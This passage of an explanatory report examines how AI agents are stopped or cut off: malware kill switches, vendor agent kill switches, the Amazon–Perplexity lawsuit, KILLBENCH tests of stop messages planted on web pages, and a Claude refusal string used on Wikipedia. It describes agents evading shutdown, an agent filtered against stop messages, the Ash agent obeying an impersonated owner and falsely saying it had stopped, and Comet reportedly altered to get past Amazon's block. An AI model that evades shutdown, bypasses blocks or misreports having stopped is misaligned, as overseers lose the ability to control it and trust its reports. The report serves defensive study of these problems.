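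Revoking one victim's credentials might not stop the worm on that victim's computer either. The worm gave all its repositories the same description, so a copy without a usable GitHub token could search for that description and use a token stolen from somebody else. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December. npm had announced in advance when it would revoke old tokens, which gave attackers a reason to hurry, and Berrueta notes that the second wave came before that deadline.

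GitLab also found what it called a dead man's switch. In the code it published, the worm checks whether it can log in to GitHub and whether its repository there still exists. If either check fails, it looks for another victim's token to use. If it can't find one, and has no npm token, it deletes the user's files and overwrites them to make recovery very hard. GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories or npm revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of computers could destroy their users' data at once.

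GitLab based this warning on the code, not on a count of wiped computers. The destructive commands are short and explicit, so there is little doubt about their purpose, but it is less certain that revoking tokens at npm would trigger them. The published code tests a borrowed GitHub token before using it, but for npm it seems to check only that it has found a token. A computer with a revoked npm token might therefore keep its files. A computer that never had either kind of token could lose its files even without a takedown, if the worm found no token to borrow.

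Disconnecting a machine running such a program before copying its disk, as investigators usually do, could trigger the deletion, because the program can't log in to GitHub without a network connection. It would be safer to freeze or switch off the machine, copy the disk, and only then revoke the credentials.

Only the computer's owner, or a cloud company renting it out, can do things in that order. npm and GitHub controlled the credentials and the repositories, but not the infected computers. npm could have refused any new package version containing the worm's files, which would have slowed the spread without affecting anyone's token. GitHub had a harder choice because the marked repositories exposed victims' secrets to everybody but also supplied the borrowed tokens that may have kept some computers from deleting their files.

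A third party revoking an AI agent's credentials could face the same problem, since an operator could add a few lines like these to the program that runs the agent. The third party normally couldn't see them. If many copies are running, it makes sense to cut off a few first and see what happens, although waiting gives the others more time to do damage.

### Kill switches on sale

Several companies now sell controls for stopping agents, including agents that a customer has bought from someone else. According to the companies' documentation, these controls are narrower than the name "kill switch" suggests.

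Okta describes its version as entirely manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorisation server that issues its tokens. After that the agent can't get new tokens, but unless the administrator separately revokes its existing ones, they remain valid until they expire, which may take an hour. Disabling the server presumably also affects any other agents that get their tokens from it. As of June 2026, suspicious behaviour didn't trigger the switch automatically, and Okta advised customers who needed a fast response to set up their own alerts and written procedures.

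Salesforce's MuleSoft puts its Agent Kill Switch at a gateway, a checkpoint that an agent's requests pass through on the way to an AI model. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that flags suspicious behaviour and another that blocks an agent after a person has reviewed the flag and chosen to quarantine it. The customer must first register each agent, make sure it carries a verifiable identity, and apply both policies to every route to a model. Nothing is flagged unless the customer also adds detection rules. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

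MuleSoft said in its launch announcement that no route in the system would carry a quarantined agent's traffic, but its documentation limits the block to routes where the customer has applied the policy. An agent with another connection to a model could therefore keep running. MuleSoft also said that a single command restores a stopped agent to its exact earlier state "without manual data repair". That may be true of the agent's permissions, but if the agent had paid a refund and not yet recorded it, someone would have to check the accounts.

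CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, one of its executives had said in September that the company didn't have a kill switch for rogue agents in the form customers might expect. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company's press release, which describes a defender terminating an agent where it runs, preventing it from restarting and cutting off its network access. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that customers can now block an agent's access to its models through a gateway. CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the machine itself soon, but has given no date. CrowdStrike (2026) likewise describes the product as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

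As with Okta and MuleSoft, a person has to operate the switch. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", and said its effectiveness will depend on how soon someone detects the problem and which systems the switch covers. Other analysts expect to learn how well it works only after customers have used it widely in live systems.

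Automatic switches exist for simpler faults. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that disables a trigger that keeps starting an agent on the same records. It is meant to avoid wasted spending and covers only agents on ServiceNow's own platform.

Blocking the model doesn't stop the program that drives the agent, revoke its tokens or cancel its queued work. It also works only if the agent's requests pass through the customer's gateway. A customer can arrange that for a bought-in agent that runs on the customer's own machines, but Drift ran at Salesloft, so its requests to a model probably wouldn't have gone that way. The thieves didn't need a model anyway, because ordinary scripts could use the tokens. Okta's switch wouldn't have helped much either if, as seems likely, Salesforce had issued the tokens for its own accounts. To end the access quickly, a Drift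 customer still had to revoke it in Salesforce and every other connected product.

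## Amazon tries to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site

Salesforce could cut off Drift because Drift had its own tokens. An agent is harder for a service to cut off when it uses a customer's ordinary login and the customer wants it there. Amazon has had this problem since 2025 with the Assistant, an agent built into Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. A customer logged in to Amazon through Comet can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. Perplexity is the builder, the customer is the operator, and Amazon is a third party that wants the agent off its site.

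### Early requests and a failed block

The two companies first clashed over Buy with Pro, a feature that let Perplexity's paying subscribers order goods from Amazon. Perplexity placed these orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon complained on 19 November 2024, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon could presumably have closed those accounts anyway, so Perplexity gave up little by agreeing.

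Perplexity's agent, Comet, uses customers' own Amazon accounts. On 4 August 2025, soon after noticing Comet in its store, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that AI agents had to identify themselves there. The fullest account of what followed is *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter from Amazon's own lawyer (Kaba, 2025). Perplexity refused, so Amazon introduced a technical measure to restrict Comet. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version that got around it. The companies talked again in September without result.

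Kaba sent the letter on 31 October and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on 3 November to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Kaba threatened legal action, but the letter was still only a request to stop. Perplexity publicly called it bullying, and Amazon sued in a federal court in San Francisco within days. In the complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it involved "code rather than a lockpick".

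Amazon had a good technical reason to go after Perplexity rather than block each copy of Comet. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Perplexity could presumably program its servers not to send instructions for Amazon's pages. That would stop the Assistant on Amazon for every customer at once, for as long as Perplexity liked, and leave the rest of Comet working. This would be about as reliable as a stop can get, but it depends on Perplexity, which wants the agent to keep running.

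### Why the agent is hard to turn away

Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, explains that an agent in a browser acts as the user and uses the same links, buttons and forms. A site therefore doesn't have to add anything to support the agent, and users can run one there whether or not the site wants them to.

Hugging Face could reject some of OpenAI's agents as bots in July 2026 because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But Comet's requests come from the customer's own computer and internet connection, with a valid login. Amazon can end the login session, but the customer can log in again through Comet. Closing the account would last longer, but then Amazon would lose the customer.

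To block only the agent, Amazon first has to recognise it. The simplest way is to check the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. The browser's maker chooses the text, so this works only if the maker cooperates. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an article by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

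Comet may send a string like Chrome's for reasons other than disguise. It is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and Chromium-based browsers often send nearly the same string as Chrome so that websites display properly. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if Perplexity did release a new version within a day to get around Amazon's block.

Another method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should stay away from. The file is only a request, so it can't stop a program that never reads it or ignores its rules. Site owners mostly use it for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. Perplexity says its assistant is not a crawler because it works only when a user asks it to, so the company could argue that such rules don't apply to Comet.

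Perplexity had also faced complaints about its crawling. In June 2024 WIRED reported that it appeared to be copying content from websites that prohibited this. Fortune (2024) reports that Amazon looked into the matter because Perplexity was renting servers from Amazon's cloud business. If the company was still a customer a year later, Amazon could have stopped Comet by suspending Perplexity's cloud account, a much more drastic step that Kaba's letter doesn't threaten. A suspension could have shut down services unrelated to shopping, and it would have alarmed other cloud customers that compete with Amazon.

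Signed identification is harder to fake. The agent signs each request with a secret key, much as in the DPoP standard that Okta recommends, and the site checks the signature against a public key published by the agent's maker. But an agent can leave out the signature. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests this way, so an unsigned agent looks to Amazon like another person shopping. Signatures therefore do little to block unapproved agents, though they are useful for letting approved ones in.

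When an agent runs on a customer's computer, its maker also has to decide where to keep the secret key. If the maker puts it in every copy of the browser, somebody will probably extract it. If the maker keeps it on its own servers, those servers have to take part in signing the requests.

A site doesn't need the agent's cooperation to track how quickly a visitor moves between pages and fills in forms, or to require an extra check before a purchase. But these methods can mistake a person using a password manager or a screen reader for a machine, and the agent's maker can change how it behaves to avoid detection. A company under attack will accept turning away some innocent visitors, but a shop that does so loses sales.

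### What each company says

Amazon argues that a business may decide which intermediaries it deals with. In a public statement, it compared Comet with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect the decisions of restaurants and airlines. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to be transparent, and the company had told Perplexity several times that Comet was not welcome unless it complied.

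Amazon's security argument is serious, because an agent that a hostile web page can take over is dangerous inside an account with a saved credit card. Kaba's letter cites press reports of an attack in which a single click could make Comet steal data. It also cites reports of tests by Brave, which makes a competing browser, and Guardio, a security firm, in which Comet opened a phishing e-mail, visited the malicious site and asked its user for bank details. Kaba also objects that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The letter does not name any Amazon customer who lost money or data because of Comet.

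Disclosure would help with this only indirectly. Amazon could watch identified agents more closely, or keep them away from payment pages, but Comet would be just as easy to trick. Amazon also makes complaints in the letter that are unrelated to security, such as that Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. A customer might reasonably accept these drawbacks in return for not having to do the shopping.

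Perplexity argues that customers should choose which assistant they use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes Perplexity's blog post as saying that an AI assistant "has exactly the same permissions you have". On this view, Amazon has no more right to ask which assistant a customer uses than to ask whether a secretary placed the order.

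Perplexity also said in its appeal brief that Amazon was trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Whatever its main motive, Amazon does have a commercial interest in keeping shopping agents out. Its letter describes billions of dollars spent on a store that guides customers to products, and customers who send an agent don't see most of that store.

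One weakness in the argument about secretaries is that a secretary who orders by phone doesn't usually pretend to be the boss and can't be taken over by a sentence hidden in a product review. The customer's consent covers the risk to their own account, but it doesn't obviously settle what risk Amazon should accept, since Amazon may have to deal with the disputed orders and returns.

### A halt order that never took effect

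Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law that Schneier raised when discussing OpenAI's agents, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the judge ordered Perplexity to stop accessing password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

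The order to halt came seven months after Amazon first complained about Comet. But Chesney gave Perplexity a week to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The Assistant could lawfully keep shopping on Amazon throughout the appeal.

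Several groups without Perplexity's commercial interest supported its reading of the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* for that digital rights group and four other organisations, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one judge at the 11 June hearing worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the order.

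On 4 August 2026, exactly a year after Amazon's first complaint about Comet, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The company must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The district court had accepted Amazon's evidence of loss. The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, and the Supreme Court has interpreted access as entering a computer system or a part of one.

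The browser on the customer's computer requests each page from Amazon and displays it. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of the page and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly, according to the brief by McSherry and colleagues. The judges found this consistent with both companies' descriptions of the system. They concluded that the customer enters Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them by sending instructions. The Assistant can't break the law because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

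The victory is slightly awkward for Perplexity because it won on the grounds that the Assistant is a tool. In its blog post the previous autumn, quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, the company had written that software used to be a tool, like a wrench, but was now also becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent".

Amazon had relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, an earlier Ninth Circuit case in which the court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity's conduct in August 2025 seems very similar, but the judges distinguished the case because they saw Perplexity's customers, rather than Perplexity, as using Amazon's computers.

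The California claim failed for the same reason, but that reason is less convincing here because California's law also covers a person who *causes* access to a computer. Perplexity counts as a person under such laws, and its servers send the instructions that make the browser request the next page. One could reasonably say that Perplexity causes that request, even if the customer does too.

### Whose permission counts

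Chesney had found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win regardless of what its customers had allowed. If that reasoning had stood, a website that wanted an agent halted could have turned its request to the builder into something close to an order by withdrawing permission and then going to court.

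The appeal judges decided that Perplexity probably wasn't the one accessing the computers, so they never had to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. They did not rule that the customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as limiting their holding to this law, this agent's interactions with Amazon and the evidence before them. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as through a claim for damages.

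The result could be different for an agent that runs in a browser on its maker's servers. Those servers would request the pages from Amazon, so the maker could not argue that it only receives screenshots. Perplexity's defense would be even weaker for Buy with Pro, because it managed the accounts. OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it could not attribute the access to a customer, although anyone suing it under the CFAA would have to show that the access was intentional.

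Amazon's refusal to allow Comet can still apply to its customers, because the judges said in a footnote that their ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against people who use Comet. The judges had themselves worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. Suing customers for breach of contract would be milder, but it would still be bad for Amazon's business.

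Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The case's facts remain unclear, but it suggests that a website can sometimes use other laws to stop the maker of such a tool. Amazon has since tried roughly the same approach against Perplexity.

### Contracts and a second agent

On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from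 Perplexity's own servers. The accusation matters a great deal if it concerns whether those servers contact Amazon directly, because the August ruling depends on the answer.

When Amazon filed the new complaint, no injunction was keeping Comet off its site. The August ruling decided only whether Amazon could get a temporary order, so the district court still has to decide whether Perplexity broke any law. Courts seldom resolve a dispute like this within three months, so the case is most likely still undecided in December 2026.

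The day before the new filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon addressed the notice to the customer, unlike page text meant to make an agent stop, and based it on the agreement that the Ninth Circuit had left intact.

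Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use such details without seeing them. The episode shows that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't declare itself, at least until the agent's maker changes it. Amazon's first block on Comet lasted less than a day by its own account, so the first few days of a block on Muse are weak evidence that it will last.

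### A request from a competitor

Neither Amazon nor Perplexity was a neutral judge of Amazon's halt request. Perplexity would have lost a prominent feature of its browser by complying. Even if Comet had been safe, Amazon would have gained by keeping customers in a store it designs, with its own AI tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the Muse dispute as part of a fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

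A safety complaint can be true even if the company making it has a commercial motive. Banks would want to know about a browser that hands over passwords, even if a rival browser company reported it. But the motive is a reason to ask for evidence that someone else can check, such as a demonstration of the attack, and whether a smaller measure would fix the problem. If a hostile page can make the Assistant spend money, Perplexity could switch off purchases until it has fixed the flaw and still let the Assistant compare prices. That would address the security complaint without keeping the Assistant off Amazon's site entirely.

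Identification is harder to settle in this way. Asking agents to identify themselves seems modest, and it would help sites stop agents that do real damage. But once Comet identifies itself, Amazon can block it completely within minutes. Perplexity therefore has a reason to hide Comet even if it accepts sensible security checks. The same power to block gives Amazon a reason to describe a ban as a request for transparency. The companies might get further if Amazon promised in advance to admit any agent that identified itself and met published security requirements.

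Amazon's treatment of other agents is some evidence about its motives. It isn't singling out Perplexity. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also blocking the agent from Meta, a business partner, and plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI. A company might block them all because it is worried about security or because it wants customers to use its own assistant. Amazon's response to an outside agent that identifies itself, protects logins and ignores the advertising would reveal more.

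In deciding whether to comply with a halt request, a recipient should also consider how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Here the harm is small, since customers can still do their own shopping. The bigger danger is that companies get used to treating these requests as commercial tactics. The bicycle shop's owner gains nothing from stopping the furniture shop's agent except an end to the letters, but the request could go to the same legal department that handles complaints from competitors.

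## Websites that tell a malicious agent to stop: the KILLBENCH experiments

Amazon addressed its notice about Muse to the customer. A website's owner can also address the agent, by putting text on a page that tells any AI model reading it to abandon its task. The owner doesn't need access to the model, the program driving it or the computer, and doesn't need to know who the operator is, because the agent fetches the message itself.

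Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether agents obey website messages that tell them to stop. Companies train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but an operator can often get past this training by disguising the request, for example as role play. A message on the page might still trigger a refusal by giving the model a new reason to treat the task as forbidden. In the paper's first version, the researchers presented AutoGuard, a system that generates such messages, and reported that it stopped malicious agents more than 80% of the time. In 2026 they rewrote the paper around KILLBENCH, a larger set of tests in which AutoGuard is one of four methods, and the new results are much less encouraging.

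### How the tests work

KILLBENCH sends agents to seven imitation websites with 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios. Five scenarios (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from SafeArena, an earlier benchmark. Lee and colleagues added three milder ones (collecting personal information, writing socially divisive content and scanning websites for security holes). They disguised every request in ten ways, because agents tended to refuse SafeArena's plain requests before they reached the message telling them to stop.

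KILLBENCH always puts the stop message on the second page the agent opens, in a form the agent is sure to receive. It therefore measures only whether an agent obeys a message it has read. On the real web, some agents would never open the page with the message, so the success rates would be lower.

The researchers built four kinds of agent. The default agent reads pages as text, and the multimodal agent can also see them. The bypass agent has standing instructions to ignore any message on a page telling it to stop. The uncensored agent runs on a version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, with the safety training removed. The researchers ran each of the other three agents on four models: Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6.

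The KILLBENCH experiments tested four messages on each agent. One was a handwritten fake system message that imitated the formatting of a developer's instructions and claimed that a safety check had disabled the assistant. Another was a legal notice, in ordinary prose, that banned automated visitors and cited real laws against computer misuse. A third was a string of characters, meaningless to a person, that an algorithm had tuned to make one model, Llama 3.1, refuse.

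One language model wrote candidate messages for AutoGuard, other models played the malicious agent, and an algorithm searched a library of 100 candidates for the one that worked best across models. The chosen message sits in a part of the page that human visitors don't see. It tells the model that nobody has authorised it to do anything on the page and that refusing is the safe choice.

### Success rates

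A run counts as a success if the agent stops as soon as it encounters the message, before doing anything harmful. The table shows successes as a percentage of the runs in which the agent had not already refused on its own.

| Agent | Model | AutoGuard | Fake system message | Legal notice | Scrambled string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Grok-4.3 | 74 | 89 | 28 | 5 |
| Default | GPT-5.2 | 83 | 97 | 73 | 11 |
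| Default | Gemma4 | 22 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Default | Qwen3.6 | 48 | 45 | 14 | 2 |
| Multimodal | Grok-4.3 | 98 | 98 | 64 | 6 |
| Multimodal | GPT-5.2 | 91 | 92 | 37 | 7 |
| Multimodal | Gemma4 | 26 | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| Multimodal | Qwen3.6 | 65 | 76 | 32 | 3 |
| Bypass | Grok-4.3 | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Bypass | GPT-5.2 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Bypass | Gemma4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bypass | Qwen3.6 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
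| Uncensored | Qwen3.5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

AutoGuard has an average success rate of 47%, compared with 46% for the fake system message, 23% for the legal notice and 4% for the scrambled string. The scrambled string reached only 14% even on the model it was tuned for, and a victim seldom knows which model is attacking.

AutoGuard stopped the multimodal agent almost every time when it ran on Grok-4.3, but only about a quarter of the time when it ran on Gemma4. The attacker chooses which model to use, and anyone can download Gemma4.

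The bypass agent is the most discouraging case because its defence is so easy for the operator to add. A few lines of standing instructions cut the fake system message's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 97% to 20%. A criminal who has heard of stop messages would presumably add such lines routinely.

Surprisingly, AutoGuard and the fake system message each stopped the uncensored agent more than a third of the time. If the messages worked only by triggering safety training, they should have failed completely on a model without any, as the legal notice did. Lee and colleagues think that removing safety training changes how a model handles its user's requests but not how it handles text on a page, so it still mistakes the message for an instruction from its developer. Safety training therefore helps the messages work, but they can sometimes stop a model without it if the model is easily fooled.

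AutoGuard did slightly better than the handwritten message, but the researchers developed its text on the three scenarios they had added. Their detailed results imply that it stopped the default Qwen3.6 agent in 74% of all runs in those scenarios, against 12% in the five SafeArena scenarios. The rate for the fake system message, which nobody had tuned, fell less steeply, from 58% to 25%.

Some of the GPT-5.2 figures may also overstate how well the messages work. GPT-5.2 abandoned 62% of the harmful tasks even with no message on the page, but the default agent abandoned only 42% with the scrambled string, which hardly works. These rates should be close, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-5.2's refusals the better messages caused. Each result also comes from a single run. The evidence from Grok-4.3 is clearer, because it finished 93% of the tasks with no message, while the default agent finished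 only 23% with AutoGuard's message.

### Harmless agents stop too

Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a set of 250 harmless tasks. It completed 79% of them with no message on the page, 22% with AutoGuard's message, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the fake system message. The messages that best stop malicious agents therefore also stop nearly all agents doing harmless tasks.

The researchers attribute AutoGuard's smaller side effects to its wording, which is meant to make the model judge the task illegitimate rather than simply obey. But the text tells the model to refuse whatever the user wants, even if the purpose is harmless, so it is a little surprising that any harmless tasks got through.

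KILLBENCH suggests putting a stop message only on pages where an agent could do real damage, such as account settings, payments and bulk downloads. That would limit the harm to legitimate agents, but an attacker who never visits those pages would never see the message. Hidden text might also be read aloud to blind visitors, because agents often read a page through the structure that browsers provide for screen readers.

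Some sites would accept stopping harmless agents too. A shop like Amazon, which wants to keep out every agent it hasn't approved, might welcome a notice that stops GPT-5.2 almost every time.

### A stop string on a Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used a message of this kind against a real agent. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of the same name that began writing articles in the first week of the month. When volunteers questioned the writing, the account admitted to being an AI agent built on Claude. Wikipedia forbids AI-generated articles, so the editor posted a special string of characters on the account's talk page, and the agent stopped posting.

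Anthropic had published the string in its documentation so that programmers could test how their software handles Claude refusing to continue. Reading the string was enough to end Claude's response, so it worked without having to persuade the model. That made it more dependable than anything in KILLBENCH, but only against Claude.

The string still had to reach the model to work. The blogger Aphyr put it on every page of his site to deter AI spam, but found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the new one. In his tests, Claude also ignored the string unless he formatted it as computer code.

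On Wikipedia the stop lasted only days. Another editor blocked the account, but blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages, and within about a week the agent was answering a question there. An editor posted the string again, but this time the agent did not stop and complained about the attempt. Another check of the agent's public code found evidence that its operator had changed the program between the two attempts.

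According to the agent's blog post *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), the sessions ended without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, because the string was still in the saved history that the program sent to the model each time. The operator cleared the history and made the program replace the string before the model could read it. The agent also submitted a similar filter, which would protect other people's agents by default, to the project that develops the program.

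The operator could be reached and was not especially hostile. Gizmodo identifies him as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive who called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' use of the string. He wanted his agent to run and needed only a short filter to do that.

The string could just as easily stop agents that were doing nothing wrong. Frichette warns in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get it into a support ticket or a shared document could halt a company's Claude-based workflow until somebody cleaned the history. He reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has disabled this effect.

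### Training agents to ignore the page

A stop message exploits a weakness that builders are trying to remove. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, explains that language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. Attackers use this for prompt injection, hiding instructions in a page or e-mail for an agent to carry out. In one set of tests, such instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

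Builders can also add a separate guard, such as the one described in *WARD* (2026), which screens web pages for planted instructions and detects them almost perfectly in several settings. A stop message closely resembles the instructions such a guard is trained to find. If the guard keeps the agent away from the page, the site's owner gets roughly what they wanted, but if it removes the text and lets the agent continue, the message is useless.

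No published test seems to have tried stop messages on an agent trained to ignore them. KILLBENCH's bypass agent comes closest, but it was only told to ignore them. Two of the researchers behind *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) helped invent the method, working separately in 2024 on decoy systems that planted instructions for hacking agents to read. They now observe that models and the programs that run them increasingly resist planted instructions, and they have designed a system that doesn't need them.

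In principle, builders could make models treat instructions to stop differently from other instructions. A model might ignore a page that tells it to send money but pause and ask its operator when a page gives a reason to stop. That would help when a well-meaning operator doesn't know what the agent is doing, but not when a malicious operator would tell it to carry on. Models also sometimes resist being switched off when no attacker is involved. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts tests in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 evaded shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, though clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

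### Defences that don't need the agent's obedience

A site can instead divert a malicious agent to a decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted bait in web applications, designed so that only an attacker would be likely to touch it. Once a visitor took the bait, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site. On 40 tasks involving critical security flaws, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real site 26 times without this defence and five times with it. On tasks that the researchers had not used to design the defence, a specialised attack program called ARTEX succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts without it and in none with it.

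In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack succeeded against the copy. Like other forms of network isolation, the defence leaves the agent running. The remaining danger is that an attack succeeds before the agent is lured to the copy.

Pasquini and colleagues use decoys to identify the model behind an attack and the program driving it. One decoy gives out fake credentials only after the visitor writes a short record explaining a change to the system. Models differ in how they word and organise this record, and some give their name when a form asks for it. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. It also identified the program in 92% of runs, though from only four candidates. It did this partly by holding a connection open and timing how long the program waited before giving up.

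Hugging Face lacked this information in July, and so had no model company to ask for provider-side revocation.

### A stranger with the owner's name

Agents can also stop too readily. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had e-mail accounts, their own files and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

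A researcher who was not Ash's owner kept asking it for private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to match the owner's. This failed in the same channel because Ash checked the permanent user ID. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of ownership. This led to the shutdown, file deletion and handover of privileges that Perez recounts. The deleted files held Ash's memory and instructions.

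The stop was the least harmful part of this, because an agent that shuts down for anyone who sounds like its owner will probably follow their other instructions too. In another of the experiments, a researcher slipped an "Agents' Security Test Day" into a document that Ash treated as its rules, and Ash e-mailed another agent to try to get it to shut down.

An agent's statement that it has stopped is also poor evidence that it has. Under pressure from an upset researcher, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute itself. KILLBENCH allows for this by counting a refusal only if the agent takes no further step towards the task.

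### What authenticating a stop command would take

Perez compares stopping an agent with pressing the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may do. The button works because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Neither is true of the furniture shop's agent. It reads every e-mail, so the bicycle shop's owner could send it a stop message at two in the morning. A competitor who wanted the furniture shop's customers to go unanswered could do the same.

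The receiver needs to check who sent the command. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving an agent its owner's permanent Discord ID, which solves the problem only on Discord. Cryptography works more widely. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a trusted monitor that sends a 64-byte encrypted command to a hardware module, which then disables or slows the AI chips. The monitor uses a secret key it shares with the module to compute a tag that fits only that command, and the module rejects any command whose tag doesn't fit.

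A shared key suits one monitor and one machine but would not suit thousands of websites, because anyone able to check a command could also forge one. Websites could instead use signed identification in reverse, with the site signing its commands and the agent's side checking them. Each command would also have to include the agent or task it covers and the time it was issued. Otherwise someone could record a genuine command and resend it later.

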